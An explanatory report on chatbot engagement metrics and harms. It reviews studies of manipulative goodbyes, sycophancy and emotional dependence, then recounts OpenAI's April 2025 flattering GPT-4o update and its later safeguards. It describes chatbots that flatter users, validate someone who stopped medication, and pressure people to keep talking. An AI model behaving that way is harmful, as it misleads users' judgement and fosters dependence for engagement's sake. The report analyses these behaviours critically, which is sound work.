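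Every manipulative reply kept people longer, but there was no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. People who got the "one more thing" reply stayed out of curiosity, and in a further experiment with 1,160 people, that reply raised curiosity but not enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three quarters of them people said again that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", which an engagement metric would count as another message.

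A launch test based on time or messages would therefore score all five manipulative replies above a plain goodbye. A test based on retention might catch three of them, since those made people significantly more inclined to quit the app. The "one more thing" reply would probably pass both tests, because it kept people longest and did not measurably raise their intention to quit.

One reason for caution about the last column is that people were imagining an app after reading a single exchange, and they may not do what they say they would. Another is that the neutral reply in that experiment was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), whereas the one in the live conversations wished people a calm and peaceful day. A warmer goodbye might have made the milder forms of manipulation look worse by comparison. The researchers also did not measure any harm other than the minute or so that people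 lost. Losing that time is a nuisance for most users, but it would matter more to someone who is trying to go to sleep every night.

### Flattery that people want more of

Clingy goodbyes irritate at least some users, but people like flattery, so it is harder to detect with a retention test. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery is. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are in the wrong. Other users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

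The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat whatever the user had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat it as the opposite, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

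After the live conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale than those who had talked to the critical one. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to use the chatbot again for similar questions. The effects on judgement were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts, where flattering replies reduced willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. People in these experiments also wrote a letter to the other person in the conflict, and 50% of those who had read flattering replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

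Random assignment shows that the replies caused these differences. It is easiest to judge whether the differences are harmful in the imagined conflicts, where outsiders had agreed that the person was at fault. For the live conversations, the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous situations, and nobody checked who had been in the wrong. Less willingness to apologise is not always harmful, because a chatbot that condemns everyone will persuade some people to apologise for things that weren't their fault.

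The comparison also includes nothing between flattery and condemnation. A company that wants to reduce flattery would not replace it with a chatbot that finds every user morally unacceptable, so the 13% difference probably exaggerates how much a sensible safeguard would reduce people's willingness to return. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 13% difference is also based on what people said after one session about using the chatbot again, and nobody observed whether they came back.

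If a company doesn't trust retention as a launch test and asks users which replies they prefer instead, it will run into the same problem, because users prefer flattering replies and also trust them more. Changing the tone probably won't help much either. When researchers made the replies warmer or more machine-like, it did not significantly change how people judged the conflict or how much they wanted to return.

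### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how daily use of ChatGPT affects people, which a single conversation can't show. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and received $100 for completing the study.

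The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three forms of chatbot and one of three kinds of conversation, making nine groups of about 109 people. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some participants were given a personal topic each day, some were given an impersonal one such as history or budgeting, and the rest talked about whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

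The form of the chatbot affected how much people used it. They spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice, which was 42% more than with text. The engaging voice did not have the worst results, which suggests that more engaging chatbots are not always worse for people. Compared with text users who spent the same amount of time, people with either voice were slightly less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use, with differences of 0.03 to 0.11 points on four- or five-point scales.

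However, comparing people who spent "the same amount of time" weakens this result. The voice changed how long people talked, so the comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment. Someone who spends six minutes a day with the text version is an unusually keen text user, whereas six minutes is about average for the engaging voice. A company deciding whether to launch the voice should compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other and count the extra time as part of the voice's effect.

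The finding that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, saw other people less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This held in every group, but participants chose how much extra time to spend, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which rules out the simplest version of that explanation but doesn't account for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably use the chatbot more and feel lonelier in the fourth, whatever the chatbot did.

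The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

OpenAI had made the neutral voice more distant and professional, which is roughly what a cautious designer might do to discourage attachment. But among people with longer daily use, the neutral voice was associated with less time with other people and more problematic use than text was. The researchers suspect that it too often failed to offer support when people needed it. Participants again chose how much to use the chatbot, so this is only weak evidence about cause, but it is a reason to test emotionally distant chatbots before assuming that they are safer.

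The trial provides less evidence about retention than its length suggests. Retention normally measures whether people choose to return, but participants were paid to return every day, so those who would otherwise have quit had a reason to continue. The results also leave out the 61% who didn't finish, so nobody knows whether they were better or worse off than those who did.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of ordinary use, surveyed 4,076 users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode. Of these, 1,743 were power users, who had been among the voice mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the others came from a random sample. The two groups gave broadly similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, but only a minority of either group did. The people who answered may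 not be typical, because the survey was an optional pop-up on the website and the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

The researchers also ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection or seeking support. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed any given sign rarely or never. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

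That distribution matters for a launch test because retention counts someone who returns once for a recipe the same as someone who returns six times for comfort. A change could make the second person much more dependent without moving the retention figure. Questionnaire averages have a similar problem. After the first week of the trial, mean emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1, so most people were near the bottom. A company trying to detect growing dependence would do better to count the people who score above some threshold than to watch the average.

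### Wanting to return without enjoying it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, examine more directly what return visits mean. In randomised trials with 3,534 people, they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to turn a trait up or down by degrees. Psychologists who study dependence distinguish between liking something (finding it pleasant) and wanting it (feeling drawn to seek it out or continue). Liking and wanting usually go together, and dependence can develop when they don't.

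In a four-week study of relationship-seeking chatbots, the researchers found evidence that people continued to want the chatbot in a way their enjoyment didn't explain. Using it brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. These findings are stronger evidence than the link between time and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial because the researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour. The lack of benefit doesn't show that the chatbots caused harm, though, and many products that people use every day do nothing for their mental health.

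Retention measures how much people want to return. If that desire can outlast their enjoyment, a steady retention rate doesn't even show that they still enjoy the conversations. A company could check for this with data it may already have, by following the same users for several weeks and comparing how often they return with how highly they rate the conversations. If ratings fall but visits don't, the company would have reason to look more closely.

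The effect of relationship-seeking was also nonlinear. Moderately relationship-seeking chatbots were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. A company that adjusted this trait through A/B tests and kept whatever users liked best would probably settle near the setting that creates the strongest attachment, without ever trying a setting that looked extreme.

### A year on Character.AI

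De Freitas and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness, mainly because people felt heard. This is consistent with the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because a conversation can make someone feel better that evening without leaving them better off a month later. Anderson and colleagues cite research showing that people often get used to things that initially improve their mood.

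The longest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional and user-made characters, and followed up with 439 of them after an average of 12 months. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they disclosed about themselves.

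None of these measures at the start had a significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, but there were small indirect associations. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users at that point tended to have lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect association of −0.03 standard deviations. On that estimate, someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would be at about the 49th percentile for wellbeing instead of the 50th. The indirect association was −0.02 for companionship and self-disclosure.

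In a second analysis, the researchers looked at time with other people. Intensive users spent less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing (0.14 to 0.15 for each standard deviation). The product is again about −0.02. The paper's subtitle, which says that AI companionship "Predicts Lower Well-Being Through Lower Human Interaction", suggests a sequence of events. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with wellbeing. The numbers would be the same if people who became depressed stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot instead.

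The study had no random assignment, and the most intensive users were less likely to complete the second survey. The service may also have changed during the year in ways the researchers couldn't see. The study therefore doesn't show that Character.AI made anybody worse off. Even if the whole association were causal, the average effect would be tiny, though some users could have been helped or harmed much more than the average.

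Three quarters of those who answered the second survey were still using chatbots. Each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start nearly doubled the odds of staying, whereas using chatbots mainly for companionship made no difference. High retention in this group reflected an established routine more than any particular need that the chatbot met. The other 108 people had stopped, and a retention test would count all of them as losses. A company could test whether that is correct by randomly giving some users a safeguard and later asking those who left how they were.

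### Measuring what happens afterwards

Anderson and colleagues propose judging a chatbot by delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision they made with its help, see their situation more clearly, or make progress towards their goals. They concede that it is hard to train a model on these outcomes. Someone may have 40 conversations before leaving a partner, and the developer can't tell from a survey three weeks later which reply helped, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Developers therefore tend to use training signals that are available for every reply, such as approval or continued conversation.

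Deciding which of two versions to launch is easier, because the company doesn't have to know which reply made the difference. It can randomly assign users to each version, wait some weeks and compare their answers. With 80% power, as in the hypothetical test of a break reminder, detecting a small effect of 0.05 standard deviations takes about 6,300 answers per group. If one user in 20 responds, the company has to invite around 125,000 people per group. Paying each respondent $10, as Zhang and colleagues did for their second survey, would cost about $125,000 in total for the two groups. That is a lot for a small companion app, but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The delay is probably a bigger problem, since a team that releases changes every week won't want to wait a month for each one.

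Low response is a more serious problem than it looks from the arithmetic, because the people who answer may differ between the groups. Suppose a safeguard annoys some users, who leave and ignore the survey. The remaining users in that group will look more content, and the safeguard will seem to have improved wellbeing. A pop-up survey inside the product makes this worse, because it can't reach anyone who has left. The company would do better to recruit people before the test starts, contact them outside the product and keep those who quit in the study. This can work quite well. About 60% of the Character.AI users in the first survey had since become inactive on the recruitment site, which left only about 480 people the researchers could contact. More than nine in ten of them replied.

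Self-reports are especially limited as a way to measure the effects of flattery. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Someone who decides not to apologise because a chatbot took their side may feel no regret three weeks later, because the flattery worked. Questions about events are less prone to this problem than questions about feelings. A company could ask whether the two people have spoken since or settled the argument, but it would still get only one side's account. Anderson and colleagues want the measures to take account of effects on other people, but a company can hardly survey the other person in the argument, who may not know that the user discussed it with a chatbot.

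A count of visits also can't distinguish someone who depends on a chatbot to translate letters from a landlord from someone who can't make a decision without it. Questionnaires about dependence address this difference more directly by including questions about whether people feel distress when they can't use the chatbot. A company could also pay randomly chosen users to stop using it for a week and see how they get on, although people's expectations could bias their answers, as Meta argued about its own experiment of this kind.

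These measures all become less trustworthy once an employee's bonus or a model's training depends on them. If a company rewards low regret, the easiest way to get it may be to have the chatbot assure people they made the right choice. If it rewards low dependence scores, a team can send the survey after a pleasant conversation or choose whichever follow-up date gives the best result. It helps to keep the surveys out of training, fix the questions and dates in advance, and have someone outside the product team run them, but these steps don't remove the temptation to drop a measure that keeps producing unwelcome results.

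Results also go out of date. The trial by OpenAI and MIT and the live experiment on flattery both used GPT-4o, and companies can replace a model before a long study of it is finished. Repeating a month-long trial after every update is unrealistic, but a company could test each new version on the same 2,000 Reddit posts and 200 goodbyes within a day, and save the long trials for changes that alter how the chatbot treats people. The short tests would show whether a chatbot has become more flattering or more likely to pressure users to stay, but not whether its users are worse off. They would also need new material periodically, because a developer who trains on the test can end up with a chatbot that responds well to those 200 goodbyes but still pressures other users.

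## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Users in a live test had liked this version, and OpenAI trusted the test even though some staff who tried it by hand thought something was wrong. The company published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. That November, Hill and Valentino-DeVries added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously.

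### How OpenAI came to count return visits

OpenAI started as a research organisation, and its staff used to judge their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, joined in the summer of 2022 after working at the consumer technology companies Dropbox and Instacart. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company, which it has since bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month.

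Some colleagues objected, and Turley recalled them asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" By April 2025 the product team had settled that argument, and the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of how ChatGPT was doing.

### How HH won

In April 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had updated several times since its release in May 2024. For the April update, engineers made many versions with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve the model's science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and gave them to a small share of users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

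OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a launch:

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on stored prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | High enough to reach the A/B test |
| Hands-on testing, or "vibe checks" | Whether replies seem helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's published rules | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off |
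| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" | Users seemed to like it |

Only the safety evaluations could block a launch by themselves. Tests for misbehaviour such as deception mostly tracked progress over time.

Choosing the most popular of several versions can favour flattery even if nobody intends it. Suppose five versions reach the A/B test, and the correlation between a version's popularity and how much it flatters is 0.5. On average, the most popular of the five will be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean for popularity, and so about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean for flattery. The figure of 0.5 is invented, but people preferred flattering replies in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which suggests that the real correlation is above zero.

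A team called Model Behavior, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did the hands-on check. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it went too far in keeping conversations going and in validating users with extravagant language. OpenAI released it anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday, when the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

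Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a more alarming reply, to a user who reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

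### The training cause

In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

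A simplified version with two signals shows how that can happen. If the ratings get a share $w$ of the total weight, a reply's reward is

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}}.$$

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main training signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the frank reply scores $0.8 - 0.3w$ overall and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$, so training favours flattery once $w$ exceeds one third. If one change moves a fifth of the total weight to ratings, the frank reply still scores higher. If two changes each do so, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI has not published its weights, but the example is consistent with its observation that each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company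 often tests small adjustments separately and then combines them.

Thumbs ratings are a risky signal because they come from the person being flattered. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. A separate rater has no stake in whether the user's business plan is brilliant. Lambert also wonders who clicks thumbs-up at all. Irritated users have an obvious reason to click thumbs-down, so negative ratings may be more informative than positive ones.

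The ratings were new, but OpenAI had been training on users' preferences for some time. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to extracts posted by ziyunli, early versions that relied heavily on this data did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But they were popular, and engineers kept using the method for later updates despite warnings from some staff that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

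The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted it and found an instruction to "try to match the user’s vibe". That claim is weak evidence alone, but Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's longer account mentions the system prompt only when describing the fix.

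### Why the review missed it

OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations did not cover sycophancy either, because they were designed mainly to catch people who want to misuse the model, which does not include users who simply enjoy flattery.

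This is hard to excuse, because sycophancy was a known problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two sets of test questions that anybody can download. OpenAI had also forbidden sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

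OpenAI concedes that the A/B test lacked the right signals too. The signals it did have were poorly suited to checking this update. OpenAI had trained the model to earn better ratings and then used ratings as one of the main measures in the test, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked. Side-by-side preferences had the same weakness, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on those as well. The rate at which users returned each day was a little more independent, but flattery can also raise it. The test needed a measure that flattery cannot improve, such as how often the model endorses a plan that outside reviewers consider foolish.

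OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help if people tire of flattery, but less if they keep coming back for it. In that case, if the company estimates long-term satisfaction from return visits, HH might have scored well on the new measure too.

### Two accounts of the decision

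OpenAI writes that it launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", but does not say which signals. It lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, which Lambert takes to mean engagement time, but it reports no figure for HH. The claim that HH brought people back more often comes from the four employees who spoke to the Times.

The two accounts are compatible, since a higher rate of daily return is a positive signal from users. But OpenAI's account suggests that it launched HH because users liked it, while the Times account suggests that retention was also a reason. In their own summary of the decision, Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that "performance metrics won out over vibes". Engagement was probably one of several reasons, but no published document shows how much weight OpenAI gave to daily return, or whether it would have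 launched HH on user preferences alone.

In May 2025, Lambert rejected the idea that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. He called the flattery a training and measurement error, and reported that people who train model behaviour at the leading companies don't have retention "remotely on their radar". That may well be true, but retention can still affect the result if their colleagues choose among finished models partly by how many users return each day. The product team did think about retention, and in an October 2025 memo it set a goal for raising daily active users.

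The two accounts conflict more sharply over what the testers said. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the testers discussed the problem in the channel but didn't use the word in their formal feedback. If the Times is right about the channel, though, staff had identified the problem more precisely than "slightly off" suggests, and OpenAI had less excuse for treating it as a matter of taste. Neither account identifies who authorised the release, a question Georgetown Law raised in July 2025.

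### Overruling the testers

In the Facebook and Instagram cases, the company held back a protective feature because of engagement metrics. Here, engagement metrics helped to justify launching a harmful change. The safeguard was the judgement of people who had tried the model, and managers overruled it. Outsiders can later see that a company has weakened a break reminder or hidden it in a settings menu, but they can't see managers overrule a colleague's opinion. Without the public outcry, they might never have heard about the testers' doubts.

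OpenAI had reasons to distrust those doubts. Kohavi and colleagues found at Microsoft that product staff are often wrong about what will work. Lambert points out that slightly odd models are common and that testers find it hard to say what is odd about them. A company that stopped a release whenever someone felt vaguely uneasy would therefore release very little. Lambert also estimates that OpenAI had something like a hundred or more measurements to consider, most of them favourable.

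However, the Microsoft result concerns predictions of how users will react. The testers at OpenAI were judging whether the model behaved as the company said it should, which the users in the A/B test were never asked. A majority of users cannot settle whether a reply breaks a rule against flattery. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post about OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

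Instead of launching or dropping HH, OpenAI could also have delayed it for a few days while staff scored some replies for flattery. Managers would then have had a flattery score to compare with the A/B results. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so a short delay should have done the company little harm.

### Back to GG

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that also had problems. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved Too Much*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

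Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI kept GG because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it. They do not give engagement as the reason, although people involved in training told the Journal that colleagues credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI may have had no version that combined the better coding with less flattery, and so had to choose between them. Hundreds of millions of people went on using a model that OpenAI's chief executive had called too sycophantic.

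The company already had warnings of a problem beyond flattery. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it could not tell how common such experiences were.

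OpenAI's immediate remedy for the restored model was modest. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the company's next major model in August, mentions an adjusted system prompt and states that such prompts affect replies less than further training does.

### The promise and the system cards

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It would block launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the launch process, would give hands-on testing more weight, and would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

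The GPT-5 system card shows that OpenAI has since built the sycophancy test that was missing in April. The company scored replies to realistic conversations, with a lower score meaning less sycophancy. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. Early A/B tests now also measured sycophancy, which was 69% less common in the fast model's replies to free users and 75% less common in its replies to paying users. This corrected the main fault in the April test, because OpenAI could now see whether a model that people liked was also sycophantic.

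However, the card gives no score that a model must reach before release. Georgetown Law had asked about such a threshold eight days earlier. OpenAI also used its sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes the offline results less convincing for the same reason that the thumbs ratings were a poor test of HH. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that this kind of training may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing, but still considers subtler flattery a large improvement in the short run.

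Later cards say less about flattery:

- OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from October, introduced tests for emotional reliance and for replies to people with possible delusions or mania. OpenAI ran them on the August model in retrospect, and only 51% and 27% of its replies complied with the company's policies, compared with 98% and 93% for the October version. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so these are not rates for ordinary conversations. The addendum has no sycophancy score.
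- OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's.
- The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, covers disallowed content, images and simulated mental health conversations, with no separate section on sycophancy.
- OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on it either.

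OpenAI may still test for sycophancy internally and block models that fail, since it never promised to publish every score, but outsiders cannot check this from the cards. The company does describe firm conditions among its precautions for a model with dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions "blocking" evaluations that Astra models had to undergo before staff could use them widely as coding agents.

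The August 2026 launch tested a related part of the promise. In simulated conversations about self-harm, designed to be difficult, 9.9% of replies from the larger new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke OpenAI's policies. That was three times the 3.3% for the June version of its predecessor, though lower than the May version's 14.8%. OpenAI called the increase over the June version statistically significant but released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online tests.

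As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring live test than to a warning from another check. This time, however, the live test measured harmful replies and not just whether users were pleased. The two results could both be right if the model had become worse only with the persistent, difficult users whom the simulation imitates. But the card gives neither the size of the live test nor a margin of error, so the test may have been too small to detect an increase in such rare replies. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate why the two tests disagreed.

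## ChatGPT after the rollback: break reminders, GPT-5 and adult mode

In the year after withdrawing its flattering April 2025 update, OpenAI introduced a break reminder that its researchers had suggested months earlier, replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, and announced and then shelved an erotic mode. It also set a goal for daily active users. OpenAI has not published A/B test results for any of these product changes, so the evidence about its reasons comes mostly from people who spoke to reporters.

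### Break reminders

The idea for break reminders came out of the trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, in which the heaviest users had the worst average outcomes. OpenAI's safety researchers told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that they thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it. After the trial's results appeared in March 2025, the suggestion lapsed for months, until reports emerged that ChatGPT had severely affected some users.

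Three employees attributed the delay to doubts about the study, which some people at OpenAI considered too small and not rigorously designed. Concern about engagement may also have contributed. The product team tracked how often people returned, and the researchers wondered how hard to push, presumably because they expected some resistance. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that the product team turned the reminder down, or that anyone estimated how much it would reduce use.

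The complaint about the study's design has merit, because participants chose how long to talk. Its size is less of a concern, since 981 people give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.09. Both complaints were reasons to test a break reminder on a random half of the people in very long sessions, which OpenAI was well placed to do.

The reminder that OpenAI launched on 4 August 2025 was a pop-up with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button was labelled as a way to end the conversation, although in the experiment with the app one sec, a clear way to turn back was the most effective part of the pause. OpenAI did not specify how long a session had to last before the reminder appeared. It promised to keep adjusting the reminders so that they "feel natural and helpful", a standard based on whether people like them rather than whether they take a break.

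The reminder posed little threat to the metric OpenAI says it watches, which is return visits rather than session length (9to5Mac, *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, 2025). TikTok had much more to lose from its time limit because it wanted to protect the time users spent in the app. Lost retention is therefore a less convincing explanation for the delay, unless the product team feared that the pop-up would annoy people enough to keep them away.

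OpenAI has not said whether the break reminders work. In October 2025 it listed them among its safety improvements but gave figures only for the model's replies, and its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) does not mention them. Outsiders don't know how many people see a reminder, how many stop chatting, or how many return soon after.

### GPT-5 and the people who wanted GPT-4o back

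GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. It flattered people less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, it gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. Outside tests mostly found it safer too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at noticing mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. The MIT lab found it much improved in simulated crises but still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. That weakness matters for retention because people who feel addicted are likely to visit often.

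OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived. Users protested that the new model was colder, and some felt they had lost a friend. Others had practical complaints. One user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and did not need a better coding model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that the industry had mostly judged new models by their test scores and given little thought to what happens when a new model replaces a companion.

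Within days, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would keep GPT-4o for paying users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman also said the company would watch how many people used the old model when deciding when to retire it. In effect, OpenAI shipped a safeguard by default and let subscribers opt out. The company cited user feedback as the reason, and no retention figure has come to light. Fear of losing subscribers is a plausible but inferred motive.

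This kind of opt-out is risky because the people who take it are probably the ones most attached to the old model. OpenAI says it reduced this risk by rerouting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. A user could therefore choose GPT-4o for everyday chat and still get a different model in a crisis, provided the software detected the crisis.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, officials said in internal meetings that the company was also retiring the model because it had found the model's potential for harm hard to contain and preferred to move people to safer models.

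Both reasons may be true, but the 0.1% figure is partly a result of OpenAI's own restrictions. Only people paying at least $20 a month could use GPT-4o, and they had to pick it from a submenu for every new chat. The figure is a share of all users, including the great majority who couldn't choose it. With so few people using the model, retiring it could hardly have reduced daily use of ChatGPT, even if all of them had left. The decision therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI would withdraw a harmful model that was still popular.

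By then OpenAI had developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with some of the warmth people missed, and users could choose a "friendly" style or adjust the warmth themselves. This didn't necessarily undo the safeguard. In the experiments on flattery by Cheng and colleagues, a warmer tone made no significant difference to how people judged a conflict, so a company can in principle make a chatbot warmer without making it take the user's side. Warmth may still increase attachment, however, because Kirk and colleagues found that moderately relationship-seeking chatbots produced the most attachment.

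### OpenAI's estimates of distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
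| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

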